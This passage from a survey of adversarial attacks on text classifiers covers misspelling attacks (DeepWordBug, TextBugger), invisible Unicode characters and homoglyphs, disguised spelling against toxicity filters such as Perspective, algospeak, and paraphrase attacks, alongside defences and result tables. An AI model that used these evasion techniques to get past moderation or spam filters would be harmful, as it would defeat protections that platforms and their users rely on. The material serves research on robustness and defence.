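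The attack then swaps two neighbouring letters, substitutes a random letter, deletes a letter or inserts one. "Computer" can become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". HotFlip uses gradients to choose the letter, but DeepWordBug doesn't search for the most damaging misspelling. Searching would gain little against a word-level model, because nearly every misspelling produces the same unknown-word vector. A random edit seldom produces another real word, since there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and perhaps 50,000 words in a dictionary.

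A limit on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two texts, keeps the altered text close to the original. A swap counts as two changes and the other edits as one. The main experiments allowed up to 30 changes. The table shows accuracy with the score that worked best on average for each victim model. This was the tail score for the word-level LSTM and the replace-1 score for the character-level CNN.

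| Dataset | Average words | LSTM: before | LSTM: random words | LSTM: DeepWordBug | CNN: before | CNN: DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 41 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 21.3% | 90.0% | 30.8% |
| Amazon reviews, two labels | 83 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 42.6% | 95.2% | 46.4% |
| Yelp reviews, two labels | 130 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% | 95.3% | 42.8% |
| Enron email, spam or not | 190 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 76.4% |

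Thirty edits is a high limit for a short text. The published algorithm keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the label has already flipped. Against the LSTM it makes one edit per word, so it misspells about 30 of the 41 words in an average news item. Any random choice of 30 words would include at least 19 of the same ones, so it is hard to explain why misspelling random words lowered the LSTM's accuracy on news by only about one point. The random attack may have made fewer changes.

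The result on the Enron emails, where 30 words are only about 16% of the text, has another explanation. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in this dataset occur in spam, so an unknown word is evidence of spam. The attack is therefore better at making the filter reject legitimate email than at making it accept spam, which is the opposite of what a spammer needs. In one legitimate message about a gas pipeline, DeepWordBug misspelt 14 of the 23 words, producing phrases such as "gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve", and the LSTM's spam score rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

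Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objects that too many misspellings may change a text's meaning irreversibly. The pipeline message comes close to this. Gao and colleagues say only that they believe most readers can understand the altered texts.

The examples transferred well between LSTMs, including ones with different word embeddings, and cut their accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. TextFooler's examples transferred much less well, probably because a synonym has a different vector in every model, whereas a misspelling is an unknown word for any model with an ordinary dictionary.

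### TextBugger

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, try several edits on each word and keep the most damaging one. There are five, shown here on the word "foolish":

1. Insert a space ("f oolish").
2. Delete a letter, but not the first or last ("folish").
3. Swap two neighbouring letters inside the word ("fooilsh").
4. Substitute a character that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish").
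5. Replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings ("silly").

The last edit is a word substitution rather than a typo. Li and colleagues expected GloVe to exclude opposites such as "worst" and "better", but GloVe vectors are not counter-fitted to push opposites apart.

TextBugger's white-box version uses the gradient of the correct label's score to find the most important words. The black-box version submits each sentence separately, discards those that do not receive the document's label, and starts with the highest-scoring sentence that remains. Within a sentence, it ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the label's score, much as TextFooler does. Both versions stop when the label flips, and give up if the text's similarity to the original, measured with a sentence encoder, falls to 0.8 or below.

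In one film review, six small edits, including "aw ful" for "awful" and "clichs" for "cliches", changed a CNN's prediction from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive. One of these edits only capitalised "no". Li and colleagues suspect that the embeddings stored separate vectors for the two forms.

The black-box version also worked on commercial services. The table gives success rates on IMDB reviews, except for Google's Perspective, which the researchers tested on toxic comments. The "corrected" columns show the success rates after they ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spell checker.

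| Service | TextBugger | TextBugger, corrected | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
| Amazon AWS | 100% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |

TextBugger changed an average of 1.2% of the words in its attack on Amazon's service, or about three in a review of 216. These figures are for the services as they were in 2018, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

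In a test, 297 crowdworkers correctly labeled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. They found 30.1% of the errors the attack had added and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Added spaces were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest.

*ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, evaluates TextBugger much less favourably. On its datasets, which include tweets and emails, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average. It also altered 97.67% of the web addresses in the tweets, and a spam message with a broken link is useless to its sender. *ReinforceBug* therefore calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate, although its own attack succeeded about 15% less often.

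### What a spell check removes

The table largely supports Ren and colleagues, since correction removed more than two thirds of TextBugger's successes on the film reviews. Some of the remaining successes used real words as replacements, and the checker corrected fewer than 10% of such replacements because they were not misspelled.

Gao and colleagues ran text through a simple autocorrect program before passing it to an LSTM news classifier that was 88.45% accurate on clean text. When DeepWordBug inserted one letter per chosen word, correction raised accuracy from 12.28% to 82.07%. For swaps, accuracy rose from 14.77% to 77.34%, and for single deletions only from 14.06% to 62.43%. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy after correction was only 33.67%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Deletions are harder to correct because they remove information and can leave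 a valid word that a dictionary check will not flag, as when "heart" becomes "hat".

Both studies generated misspellings without reference to the corrector. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses a harder test, in which the attacker sees the labels that the classifier and corrector produce together and can search for misspellings that get past both.

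The attacker can swap two letters, drop or add a letter, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It cannot change the first or last letter of a word, function words, or words of fewer than four letters. For one edit per sentence, it tries every allowed edit, so the resulting accuracy is the exact worst case for these edits, not just an upper bound. For two edits, it keeps the most damaging single edit and tries every possible second edit, which could miss a more damaging pair.

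One edit lowered BERT's accuracy on SST film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. These edits preserved meaning much better than most synonym attacks do. In a small reader test, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

BERT was also easier to attack than a simpler word-level LSTM, whose accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. BERT can still use the intact pieces of a misspelt word, but it splits each misspelling into a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker can try misspellings until one works. The LSTM maps almost every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same unknown-word vector, so trying more of them rarely helps.

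### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate network that predicts the intended word at each position in a sentence. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. Swapping inner letters therefore has no effect, since "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give the same input. The other edits change the counts, so the network has to infer the intended word from the surrounding ones.

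The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for words it cannot identify. Pruthi and colleagues tried three. The "pass-through" rule leaves the word unchanged, the "background" rule uses a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and the "neutral" rule substitutes a word with no bearing on the label, such as "a". The table compares these rules with other defences for BERT.

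| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker (After the Deadline) | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

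Retraining barely helped, because BERT did not learn to handle misspellings of words absent from the retraining examples. The spell checker recovered about half of the accuracy lost to one edit, and the neutral recogniser recovered about two thirds.

The background rule gives the most accurate correction, with 6.9% of words wrong in a test on heavily misspelt reviews, compared with 10.6% for the neutral rule. Yet the neutral rule protects BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They misspell one word of a sentence in all n allowed ways, run the recogniser on each version, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

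sensitivity = average over sentences of (number of different inputs ÷ n).

For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background rule and 11.3% with the neutral rule. 100 misspellings therefore give the attacker about 30 different inputs to try with pass-through, but only about 11 with the neutral rule. A less accurate corrector can be safer than a more accurate one if it makes the same mistake every time.

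### How correction goes wrong

The neutral rule achieves consistency by discarding words the recogniser cannot identify. If the recogniser fails on a misspelt "dreadful", BERT receives "a" instead, and a review whose verdict depends on "dreadful" no longer contains that word. An attacker who knows the rule can delete chosen words by misspelling them so that the recogniser fails.

The neutral rule also damages text that nobody has attacked. Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. The neutral rule reduced clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. It wrongly changed some correctly spelt names, which matter in this task because two sentences about different people are not paraphrases. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89.0%, and its accuracy after one edit was 84.5%, compared with 60.0% for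 unprotected BERT. The better rule therefore depends on how much the task relies on rare words. Medical or legal text would also contain many words outside the vocabulary of a recogniser trained on film reviews.

Gao and colleagues also object that their spelling corrector could not process texts in batches, which makes it slow at scale, and that it could hide an attack. If a sender conceals malicious content in a deliberate misspelling, the corrector fixes the spelling and the classifier cannot distinguish the message from a normal one.

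### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some edits leave nothing for a reader to notice. Computers store text as numbered characters under the Unicode standard, which covers more than 140,000 of them, and different sequences can look the same on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to use this:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
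- Homoglyphs replace a letter with a twin from another alphabet.
- Reordering characters, which exist for languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletion characters, such as the backspace, erase a neighbouring letter on screen but leave it in the stored text.

Boucher and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to place edits that don't change the text a reader sees, so the correct label is hardly in doubt. In one example, they added stray letters to an insult, each followed by a backspace that hides it from the reader, and a toxicity classifier's score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. They report that one such edit can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three are enough to break most models.

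These edits disrupt tokenisation in the same way as typos. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, notes that a BERT classifier turns the altered words into unknown tokens or the wrong subwords. In that study, the attack often picked names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites research on detectors of AI-written text which found that replacing 10% of the characters with homoglyphs changes the tokenisation 70% of the time.

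Attackers have used such characters in real attacks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that hid zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

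The obvious defence is to normalise the text, converting it to a standard form before tokenisation. A filter for English can delete zero-width spaces and backspaces. A multilingual service can't safely delete all invisible characters, because some have legitimate uses. Persian spelling depends on the zero-width non-joiner, which keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Removing the reordering characters can scramble a sentence that mixes English and Arabic.

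Homoglyphs are harder to normalise. Unicode normalisation turns decorative letters, such as mathematical bold, into plain ones, but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a real letter of another alphabet. Replacing it requires a separate table of look-alikes, which would corrupt Russian text if the filter applied it everywhere. It is also unclear which characters the table should include. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and another of characters that people tend to confuse. Some look-alikes involve no foreign characters, and no table can safely merge them. Boucher and colleagues point out that a capital "I" can pass for a small "l", and "rn" for "m".

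*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) uses this looser resemblance in its attack, VIPER, which swaps characters for visually similar ones. The swaps greatly reduce the performance of the tested models but have little or no effect on human readers. One of the paper's proposed defences gives the model character vectors based on appearance, so that similar shapes have similar vectors. Boucher and colleagues suggest drawing the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition, which removes invisible characters and many homoglyphs but takes extra computation. PIXEL, a model that *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares with BERT, skips the tokeniser and works directly from such an image.

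### Typos and newer models

Many recent studies test models on random typos instead of typos chosen to fool them. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a comparison of training methods, applies Pruthi's four edits as fixed noise and distinguishes this from an attack that adapts to each model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces a typo generator that imitates human typing, for example by making more errors in longer words. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), typos harmed the prompted language models more than the three other kinds of noise tested.

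A classifier's robustness to random typos is weak evidence that it will withstand an attack. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in film reviews, they flipped at most 2.7% of the labels, while the white-box version of TextBugger flipped between 80% and 95% on the same models.

*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT, a newer encoder, as a detector of AI-written text after adversarial training on altered examples. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine-written text above a random human one, was about 0.998 for simple character edits, 0.982 for keyboard typos and 0.967 for homoglyphs. But a detector in use has to keep false alarms rare, and with false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 59.3% of the texts that combined several kinds of character edit.

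## Disguised spelling against toxicity filters

Toxicity filters face misspelling attacks from ordinary users as well as from software, because a commenter can change a letter in a blocked insult and post it again. Researchers have studied one such filter, Perspective, since its launch in February 2017. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs it as a free service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

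### Nine phrases in 2017

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, attacked the service in the month it opened. They took nine sample phrases from its demonstration website, most containing a mild insult such as "stupid" or "idiot", and edited the insulting words by hand. They inserted a full stop inside a word, put spaces between all its letters, doubled a letter, or swapped two letters. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Doubling one letter of "idiot" lowered the score of a phrase about climate change from 84% to 20%.

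Hosseini and colleagues edited nine phrases by hand, trying changes until the score dropped, so their results show that the filter could fail but not how often it did. They found it somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words. However, a change that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on that word in others, so an attacker could keep a list of successful spellings.

The classifier also made the opposite error. When "not" was added to the phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still received 83%. Both errors suggest that the classifier relied heavily on individual words, since it missed insults when the word was unfamiliar and reacted to familiar ones even when the sentence negated them.

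### What changed afterwards

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, resubmitted the same nine altered phrases, and their average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72. How much this protected a website depends on its threshold. Only one of the nine now scored below 0.40, Perspective's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". But a site that blocked only comments scoring 0.80 or more would have stopped all nine original phrases and let six of the altered ones through.

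Gröndahl and colleagues then removed the spaces from the original phrases and added one friendly word, which brought all nine below 0.40. Eight scored between 0.35 and 0.37, regardless of the insult. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that most misspelt or random words scored 0.34, so the service may have recognised nothing in the text and returned something close to a default score.

The old examples may have stopped working because Jigsaw trained on the published phrases or because it improved the model more generally. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public list of changes, although they accept that new slurs and coded language made updates necessary. They cite a test in which a later version reclassified about 10,000 text prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Attacks on Perspective from different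 years may therefore have targeted quite different models.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor from Jigsaw that was meant to handle disguised spelling better. The new model reads raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, instead of using a fixed vocabulary. At each position it considers blocks of one to four bytes and learns how much weight to give each, so a new spelling doesn't become an unknown word.

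Lees and colleagues tested the new model on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with look-alike characters or strings. It beat the existing Perspective model and two subword models at every level of substitution, though all four models got worse as more letters were replaced. The researchers neither designed the substitutions to match what people write nor searched for the most damaging ones. Jigsaw deployed the new model in December 2021, but only for ten new languages. English, the language of the earlier attacks, kept its old model at that point. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic text when they tested the service.

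Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted new usage requests only until February 2026, and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse discuss moving to general language models. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that it can still be studied, but nobody will be able to repeat the attacks or try new spellings without the live service.

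### Seven hate-speech classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues worked mostly on seven academic models they could run themselves. Two used character n-grams (sequences of up to five characters) and five used words. The researchers altered only the hateful texts and measured each model's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts it detects with the share of texts it flags that are actually hateful. A score of 0 means the model detected essentially none of the hateful texts. F1 scores are not comparable with attack success rates.

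The attacks swapped letters inside words, replaced letters with numbers, added or removed spaces, or appended 10 to 50 harmless words. In the table, "CNN+GRU" is a convolutional network combined with a network that reads words in order. The appended words in the table are common English words.

| Model and training data | No attack | Swapped letters | Numbers for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Words appended |
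|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets (first set) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets (second set) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets (third set) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
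| LSTM, tweets (second set) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word regression, tweets (first set) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The character models held up better because a changed letter destroys only the sequences that contain it. If someone doubles the second "i" in "idiot", the pieces "idi" and "iot" survive, but a word model treats the result as an unknown word. Removing all the spaces turns a message into one unknown word, and the word models missed nearly everything when this was done. The character models lost only the sequences that included a space. Training them on text without spaces lowered their scores by at most three points and made attacks that change word boundaries ineffective.

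Both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word models on tweets, so some of the difference between them may come from the data, although the result for removed spaces follows from how word models work. The changes were also mostly random, and the character models might have done much worse if the letters had been chosen with gradients, as in HotFlip.

Adversarial training undid much of the damage. It worked especially well when letters were replaced with numbers, because that attack always made the same substitutions. The second CNN+GRU model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.77. Adversarial training barely helped word models when spaces were removed, because training on a message written as one string helps only if the identical message appears again.

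Appended words hurt the character models more than any spelling change did. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that adding abuse to a friendly message makes it abusive, while an abusive message stays abusive even when friendly words are added. A classifier that weighs all the words together treats the two cases alike. They suggest detectors that look only for hateful material, although such a detector would still need to recognise disguised words.

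### Misspellings that people write

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected misspellings that people already use, whereas the attacks described so far follow rules that researchers invented. Their method, ANTHRO, draws on more than 18 million texts from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and news comments, mostly chosen because they contained offensive language. It extracted over 600,000 altered spellings, including many of harmless words, such as "Hi-Larious" for "hilarious".

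ANTHRO groups spellings by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also treats look-alike symbols as letters. At the setting used for the attack, it keeps the first two characters instead of one, which separates more words that only share consonants. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

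Words with the same code can still differ in meaning, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance. The attack allowed a distance of at most one, which would exclude "dirrrty" because it has two extra letters. The attack works much like TextBugger, but tries the collected spellings of each word instead of TextBugger's own edits.

Le and colleagues first checked whether people use the spellings that each attack produces. They generated variants of five common swear words and measured the share that at least 50 Reddit users had written. It was 82.4% for ANTHRO, 51.6% for TextBugger and 0% for DeepWordBug. ANTHRO had an advantage because Reddit was also one of its sources.

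They then attacked classifiers of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks. VIPER swaps characters for visually similar ones, and the version of DeepWordBug used here also relied on look-alikes instead of its original typos. The "cleaned" columns show the results after software removed accents, converted look-alikes and corrected spelling.

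| Attack | BERT | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58.0% | 2.3% | 44.0% | 1.7% |
| VIPER | 7.3% | 11.0% | 99.7% | 11.3% |
| TextBugger | 82.7% | 69.0% | 78.7% | 63.7% |
| ANTHRO | 75.0% | 63.0% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% |

ANTHRO's human spellings did less damage than TextBugger's against BERT, which ignored capital letters, but more against RoBERTa, which did not. People often change capitals for emphasis, and none of the other attacks did so. The success rates of about 83% and 91% in Le and colleagues' summary are for the combined attack, which could choose from both sets of spellings.

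Readers' judgments favoured ANTHRO more clearly. Le and colleagues took toxic comments on which both ANTHRO and TextBugger had fooled BERT, and showed people each original with its two altered versions. Mechanical Turk workers thought ANTHRO's version better preserved the meaning, with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Professional annotators gave it 0.75. Both groups also thought a person was more likely to have written ANTHRO's version, with scores of 0.71 from the workers and 0.70 from the professionals. Annotators described ANTHRO's spellings as closer to real typos and to the sound of the word, and some recognised them from Reddit or YouTube. Each score rests on only about 50 comparisons, and the scores don't measure how many of the altered comments kept their meaning.

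A network given only sound codes cut ANTHRO's success on toxic comments to 14%, but the combined attack still succeeded on 86%, because many of TextBugger's typos change the sound. The combined attack also lowered Perspective's precision on 200 toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.12. By precision, Le and colleagues presumably mean the share of comments flagged, since every comment was toxic. When they put human misspellings into half of each sentence at random, the figure was still 0.82. The drop to 0.12 therefore depends on a program that chooses the spellings, and most commenters do not have one.

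### Coded spelling on social platforms

Users can also agree on disguises among themselves. *Algospeak* is language that people adopt to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) notes that people use such words to discuss sensitive topics, such as "unalive", which can stand for killing, death or suicide. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) lists other forms on TikTok, including numbers within words ("str8"), symbols in place of letters, emojis, and new phrases modelled on old ones. According to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), Chinese political activists have replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same.

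People disguise spellings for different reasons. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use coded language to get around moderation they consider excessive, partly because they lose income when their posts are hidden. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a harmful use, in which a community invents new spellings each time a platform bans its terms. A spelling alone does not show why the writer chose it, or whether the writer was trying to evade a filter at all. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) notes that online slang also develops naturally because short forms make communication easier.

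Interviews can show what users were trying to do, but not whether it worked. A coded post that is still online may have escaped the filter, or the filter may have allowed the same content in plain spelling. Posts that the platform removed are usually missing from the sample. Measuring success would require sending the same message in plain and coded form to the same filter under the same conditions.

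In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) ran a controlled version of this comparison with language models. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised them with seven strategies at five strengths, making 700 texts. Seven models judged whether each text was misinformation and, separately, tried to recover the original words. With GPT-4o-mini, half of the statements escaped detection after an average of 2.7 code words, but after a single code word the model could recover the original wording in only 40% of cases. By contrast, the model could usually recover the original words from altered spellings that produced no real word, and it still flagged more than 80% of these statements at the highest strength.

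Fillies and colleagues propose measuring the point at which most of the audience stops understanding. Their own estimate of that point is doubtful for human readers because the study included no human participants. A community that shares a code may understand it perfectly even when a model cannot decode it. The study also used the same models as readers and as filters, so a disguise that defeats one will probably defeat the other.

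### Readers who know, and harmless comments

Most studies of synonym attacks consider an altered text worse if readers notice the changes. Being noticed matters less for disguised spelling, which only has to stay readable. The intended reader of a coded comment may know the code, and the target of an insult will understand it even if the misspelling is obviously deliberate. Being noticed matters more if a human moderator checks the comments, which is why Le and colleagues made natural appearance one of their goals.

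A filter's errors on harmless text matter more than its errors on toxic text, because each can silence someone who has done nothing wrong. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Jigsaw's early tests found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces such errors to training comments in which words for race, religion and gender appeared mostly in abusive contexts. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech.

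Defences against disguised spelling can add to these errors. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a spell checker may increase false alarms, for example by changing an unusual but harmless word into an insult. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. If a new defence raises the catch rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 7%, the filter catches 10 more toxic comments but wrongly flags 196 more harmless ones. An attack success rate calculated only on toxic comments would reflect the extra catches but not the extra false alarms.

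## Paraphrase attacks, from sentence templates to detectors of AI-written text

Synonym swaps and misspellings leave most of a text unchanged, so researchers can limit them by capping the number of altered words or letters. A paraphrase attack rewrites whole sentences, and the number of changes is then a poor guide to whether the meaning has stayed the same. "Skip this film" and "Spend your evening on something else" give the same advice but share no words, while "The critics liked it, but I did not" and "I liked it, but the critics did not" contain the same words but report opposite opinions.

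Paraphrase attacks have no useful limit on word overlap, so checking them depends on judging whether the two texts mean the same thing. Sentence encoders already do poorly at telling apart sentences that differ by one wrong word, and for paraphrases they also have to match sentences that share few words. The first paraphrase attacks targeted sentiment classifiers and similar models. Since 2023, most have targeted detectors of AI-written text.

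### Rewriting a sentence to fit a template

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network, SCPN, to rewrite a sentence with a chosen grammatical structure. Training it required millions of pairs of sentences with the same meaning, which they took from a collection of more than 50 million pairs made by back-translation. The collection's makers started with English sentences and their Czech translations, used a translation program to turn the Czech back into English, and paired each result with the original English sentence.

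A parser then described the structure of each sentence as a tree. The top two levels of the tree are the sentence's template. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase ("she") and a verb phrase ("drove home"). During training, SCPN received one sentence of a pair and the full tree of the other, and learned to produce that other sentence.

The attack has four steps:

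1. It draws ten templates at random from the 20 most common in the training data.
2. A second network expands each template into a full tree.
3. SCPN rewrites the sentence to fit each tree.
4. A filter discards any rewrite whose word sequences overlap too little with the original (a minimum of 0.5) or whose encoder similarity is below 0.7.

The overlap rule requires even this attack to keep much of the original wording. The attack chooses templates without using the victim's output, so it needs only labels and at most ten altered texts.

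Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTM classifiers on SST and on SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences. They called a text "broken" if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one rewrite wrongly. For comparison, they tested back-translation without templates. Crowdworkers labelled 100 adversarial examples from each method, and an example counted as valid if they chose the original label.

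| Dataset | Method | Texts broken | Valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

The first column appears to count all held-out texts, including those the classifier misclassified before the attack. If the LSTM labels about 83% of them correctly, as it does on the SST test set, SCPN's attack success rate on SST is about 50%. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough share of texts with a valid adversarial example. On SST, this is 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation.

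In one example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the LSTM changed its label. The rewrite keeps the meaning and nearly all the words. Another rewrite dropped the opening words "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review, which removes part of the reviewer's opinion, though the review's original label may still be correct.

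In a separate test of paraphrase quality, workers judged 62.3% of SCPN's filtered outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases. Back-translation did about as well, so controlling the structure barely reduced quality. The worst outputs came from templates that did not suit the sentence. For example, a question template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

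Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the share of broken texts from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Iyyer and colleagues caution that this shows robustness only to the templates they used.

### Rules that flip many predictions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for errors that recur across many texts, rather than the individual errors found by rewriting one sentence at a time. They also started with back-translation, through Portuguese and French, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's prediction. They generalised these paraphrases into replacement rules and selected rules that preserved meaning at least 90% of the time, flipped many predictions and did not duplicate one another.

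One such rule, replacing "movie" with "film", flipped 2% of the correct predictions of a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. For example, the prediction for "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" changed from negative to positive. Replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4% of correct predictions. In a question-answering model, doubling the question mark at the end of a question flipped 202 correct predictions, or 3%.

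These percentages are far below the success rates of attacks that search for a weakness in each text. But once someone has found a rule, applying it takes no search or queries, and substitutions like "film" for "movie" are common in ordinary writing. Developers can also act on a rule more easily than on a list of unrelated failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested more directly than Iyyer and colleagues whether altered sentences kept their meaning. At least ten workers rated how close each altered sentence was to its original, from 1 to 5, and it counted as equivalent only if the median rating was 4 or more. By this standard, the best automatic paraphrase was a valid adversarial example in 26% of 300 trials on sentiment sentences. Workers who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten attempts and immediate feedback from the classifier, succeeded in 25%. Workers who picked the best of five automatic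 paraphrases succeeded in 33%.

The automatic paraphrases changed only 9.0 characters on average, while the human-written ones changed 43.3. Most of the automatic paraphrases were therefore closer to word substitution than to rewriting, which may have made it easier to preserve the original meaning.

Experts also reviewed the rules and accepted, on average, 17.3 of 20 for a sentiment model but only 8.7 of 20 for a model that answers questions about images. Retraining the sentiment model on 16 accepted rules reduced the share of correct predictions that those rules could flip from 12.6% to 3.4%, while the error rate on ordinary text stayed about the same.

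### What paraphrase means for an AI-text detector

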